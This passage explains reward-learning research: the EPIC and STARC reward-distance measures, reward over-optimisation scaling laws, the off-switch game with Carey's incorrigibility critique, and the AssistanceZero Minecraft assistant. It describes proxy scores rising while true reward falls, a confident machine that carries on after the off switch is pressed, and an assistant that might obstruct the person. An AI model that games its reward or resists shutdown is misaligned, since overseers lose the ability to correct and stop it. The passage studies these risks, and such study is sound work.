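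Gleave and colleagues used another of Fu and colleagues' tasks, in which a simulated point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways, trained new policies on each, then moved the wall and did so again. The table shows returns under the true reward, where higher is better, and a measure of each reward's distance from the true one:

| Reward used for training | Distance from the true reward | Original maze | Wall moved |
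|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Split discriminator, reward on states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Split discriminator, reward on states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", built to fool the measure | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies trained alongside the two discriminators' rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze. Anyone who watched only those policies would have approved both rewards, but the rewards were useless for training a new policy, even in that same maze.

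The table also shows how the training process can make the result misleading. With the wall moved, the policy trained on the true reward did worse than the one trained on the reward inferred from comparisons. Performance is measured by the true reward, so no other reward could be a better training target, and the difference must come from the training.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

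If researchers know the true reward, as they do in a benchmark, they can compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other would count harmless shaping and rescaling as errors. Gleave and colleagues' measure, called EPIC, removes both:

1. Choose a distribution over states and actions, and a set of moves on which to compare the rewards.
2. Standardise each reward by replacing $r(s,a,s')$ with
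$$r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big],$$
where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws from that distribution.
3. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over the chosen moves. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

If shaping raises the potential of $s'$, the reward for moving to $s'$ rises, the average reward for leaving $s'$ falls, and the two changes cancel. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation.

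Suppose that in the two rooms joined by a door, every move that ends in room 2 has a true reward of 1 and every other move has 0. The learner finds a version shaped with a potential of 10 in room 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and all draws equally likely, the steps give:

| Move | True reward | Learned reward | Both, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Room 1 to room 2 | 1 | 10 | +0.5 |
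| Room 2 to room 1 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Stay in room 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

For the second row, the learned reward averages 5 over moves from room 1, −5 over moves from room 2 and 0 overall, so the standardised value is $10 + 0.9 \times (-5) - 5 - 0 = 0.5$. The two standardised rewards are identical, so their distance is 0. If a learner wrongly inferred that the person dislikes using the door and has no preference between the rooms, its reward after standardising would have a correlation of 0 with the true one and a distance of 0.71 from it. The opposite of the true reward has a distance of 1.

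A distance near 0 guarantees that the best policy for the learned reward is nearly the best for the true one, even if the transitions change. But the guarantee is loose, because it multiplies the distance by $16/(1-\gamma)$, which is 160 here, and by another factor that grows if the policies make moves that were rare in the comparison.

The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A point moving at random rarely reaches that spot, so the distance between the two rewards was only 0.02 when measured on random moves. The distance rose to 0.40 when Gleave and colleagues mixed in an expert's moves, so that the data included random moves on both sides of the wall.

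Trying to cover every transition causes a different problem. EPIC draws $s$ and $s'$ independently, so in an office of 400 cells, about 99% of its pairs are moves that no one could make in one step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that a learned reward has arbitrary values for such moves because its training data contained nothing like them. They instead draw next states from a model of the environment. In two simulated tasks, the resulting distances were better than EPIC's at predicting how well policies would perform.

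Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and also removed the ambiguity in how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. One version of their measure replaces the reward of each action with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is any fixed policy, then rescales the result to a standard size and measures the difference. They prove that a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, counted as a share of the range of possible returns. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and the measure by Wulfe and colleagues.

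The guarantee applies only to one set of transition probabilities. A learned reward that gives 9 for trying the door may have a distance of 0 while the door works but a large distance once somebody bolts the door. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transitions of the environment where the machine will operate, which helps if somebody knows them in advance. Distances estimated from samples can also be far too high. In a simulated robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, although it still ranked closest of the four rewards tested.

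Outside a benchmark, nobody has the true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting the largest group of rewards that match. This can catch chance errors in training, but methods that share a wrong model of the person will produce the same wrong reward.

### When the score rises and the true reward falls

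A learned reward can also be accurate almost everywhere and still fail when a machine maximises it. Suppose a chatbot writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Ordinary answers have true rewards that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. But one answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns a score of 10, although its true reward is −5.

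| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |

This is over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward falls. A test on hidden comparisons would barely reveal the problem, because only one pair in 500 includes a trick answer. The search makes the problem serious because it selects a trick answer whenever one turns up.

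*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when the errors in the score are normally distributed and independent of the true reward, the true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly. It falls only when the errors are of another kind, such as rare large ones.

Measuring the effect precisely with human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a person and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised language models against these proxies. As optimisation continued, the true reward first rose and then fell.

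They measured optimisation by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the tuned model from the starting model. For choosing the best of $n$ answers, this divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \quad \text{for the best of } n, \qquad R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning,}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues fitted that formula to data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions for $n$ up to 60,000.

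Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave a higher true reward, but the reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The KL penalty in the standard training procedure had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't give a better true reward for a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

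Overoptimisation can also occur in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods of this kind.

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Imagine that each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ answers and reveals nothing about the rest. Even a perfect learner therefore can't do better than to find the best of $2M$ random draws. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and a fraction $p$ of all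 answers suit a given prompt, the average gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.9\sigma$, and a million allow at most $5.4\sigma$, only 38% more. The formula also suggests optimising only until $K$ is on the order of $\log(pM)$, because the comparisons can't support further improvement beyond that point.

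Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the person, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on $M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation, including with different model sizes and noisy labels. This relationship is the best available guide to how much data an optimiser needs, but in all these studies another model supplied the "true" reward. A proxy may resemble a larger language model in ways that it doesn't resemble people, so over-optimisation against real preferences could begin earlier.

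### The off-switch game

A machine that can't be sure of its reward can still let a person stop it. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small model, the off-switch game, to study when a machine would have a reason to allow this. In the game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting to see whether the person presses the switch.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +1 to the person and 0.4 that it is worth −1. The person knows the true value but makes the wrong decision with probability $e$.

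| The machine's choice | If the action is good | If the action is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Defer to a person who errs | $1 - e$ | $-e$ | $0.6 - e$ |

Deferring to a faultless person is the best choice because the person blocks every harmful action and no others. Nobody has to program obedience as a separate goal. The machine defers because the person has information it lacks and both have the same objective, as in the cooperative game.

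Deferring stops paying when $e$ reaches 0.4. More generally, if the machine thinks the action is good with probability $p$, acting is worth $2p - 1$ and deferring is worth $p - e$, so deferring is better than acting only if

$$e < 1 - p.$$

The machine will wait for a person only if that person is wrong less often than the machine expects to be. A machine that is 95% sure its action is good won't wait for someone who errs 10% of the time. If that person pressed the switch anyway, the machine would still assign a probability of 0.68 to the action being good, and would carry on if it could.

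That would be right if the machine's 95% were justified. Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programmer's mistake in the prior or in the reward function's form can remove the machine's incentive to obey. If the prior leaves out the possibility that an action is harmful, $p$ is 1 and the machine never has a reason to wait, even when the action is harmful. A wrong model of the person can have the same effect. The learner that assumed the newcomer knew all three routes gave the truth a probability of about 1 in 9,000. With stakes of +1 and −1, it would defer only to someone who erred less than once in 9,000 decisions.

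Guessing a low rationality coefficient $\beta$, though a sensible precaution, can backfire here because it can lead the machine to underestimate how reliable the person is at the switch. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational person errs 27% of the time, and deferring is worth 0.33. A machine that assumes $\beta = 0.1$ predicts an error rate of 47.5% and calculates the value of deferring as only 0.125, so it acts at once instead of deferring.

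One reply is to make the machine uncertain about its own model. Suppose the machine from the newcomer example assigns a 10% probability to its whole model being wrong, and in that case treats the action as equally likely to be harmful or good. Its $p$ falls to about 0.95, so it defers to anyone who errs less than 5% of the time. This is a large improvement, but somebody has to choose the 10%, and the machine must not let a long run of misread evidence reduce it to almost nothing.

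*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that when people make mistakes, a machine that correctly infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order. But the paper also studies how a machine could detect that its model is wrong, and recommends erring on the side of obedience.

Carey proposes that obeying a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified part of the machine, instead of an entire prior. This seems safer, since a developer can test a small component but not a prior over everything people might want. However, a machine that stops only because of a built-in component has no reason of its own to keep the switch working or to tell the person what they need to know, so the proposal gives up the attractive feature of the off-switch game.

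### An assistant that plans while unsure

The off-switch game has one decision and two possible rewards, whereas a useful assistant has to make thousands of decisions while its estimate of the person's goal changes. The assistant would also rarely help if it were as cautious as the machine that avoided everything its proxy reward hadn't covered.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built such an assistant for a version of the game Minecraft. A person builds a house of blocks from a plan, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both receive +1 for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each mistake. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, whereas earlier studies of such games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

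The first attempt used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, the assistant doesn't yet understand the plan and mostly places blocks wrongly, so the main thing it learns is to stop placing them. The reward also depends on what the person does, which makes it hard to tell whether the assistant helped.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network reads everything that has happened so far and outputs four things: promising actions, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house, and the person's probable next action. The assistant uses these to simulate many possible continuations, scores each one by its expected reward given what it believes about the plan, and picks an action. This is the search method of AlphaZero, a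 program that plays chess and Go, with predictions in place of the known rules. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it with a simulated person on houses that weren't in the training data:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with extra rewards and hints | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
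| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The improved PPO assistant was rewarded only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

Training an assistant requires a model of the person it will help, and the choice of model strongly affected the results. Simulated people trained only to maximise reward, including an approximately Boltzmann-rational one, finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. These models predicted real people's actions very badly and produced the worst assistants. Models that imitated recorded human play predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 44% in five minutes.

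The researchers used this model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like commercial ones. One predicted what a person would build next and acted when it was confident, like a program that autocompletes code. The other was a version of the first, fine-tuned on recordings of an expert helper. Each saved the simulated person only about 5 of 245 actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65.

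Sixteen people then built the same house repeatedly. After practising, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections and, when somebody removed one or two wrong blocks, removed the others.

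This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty about a goal can work on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it beats current ways of training assistants. The fine-tuned assistant used for comparison was trained on only nine recorded sessions with a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard for people to judge a single action, such as a step to the left or right. The exact form of the reward was also given, so the assistant had to infer only which house the person wanted, not whether they wanted one. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game with written tasks as hidden goals and another language model as the judge, but they haven't built it. The quality of the judge and the simulated user would limit how good the assistant could be.

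*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well any assistant can do in such games over many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see, and the assistant responds to the person's action. The two have to settle on what each action means while also using it to earn reward. Even with 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies.

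Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over time, the pair's average reward reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and typical games may be much easier. The guarantee is hard to apply in practice because the person must follow an algorithm too, and the assistant must see the reward after every round. An assistant that has to infer what somebody wants usually can't see the reward.
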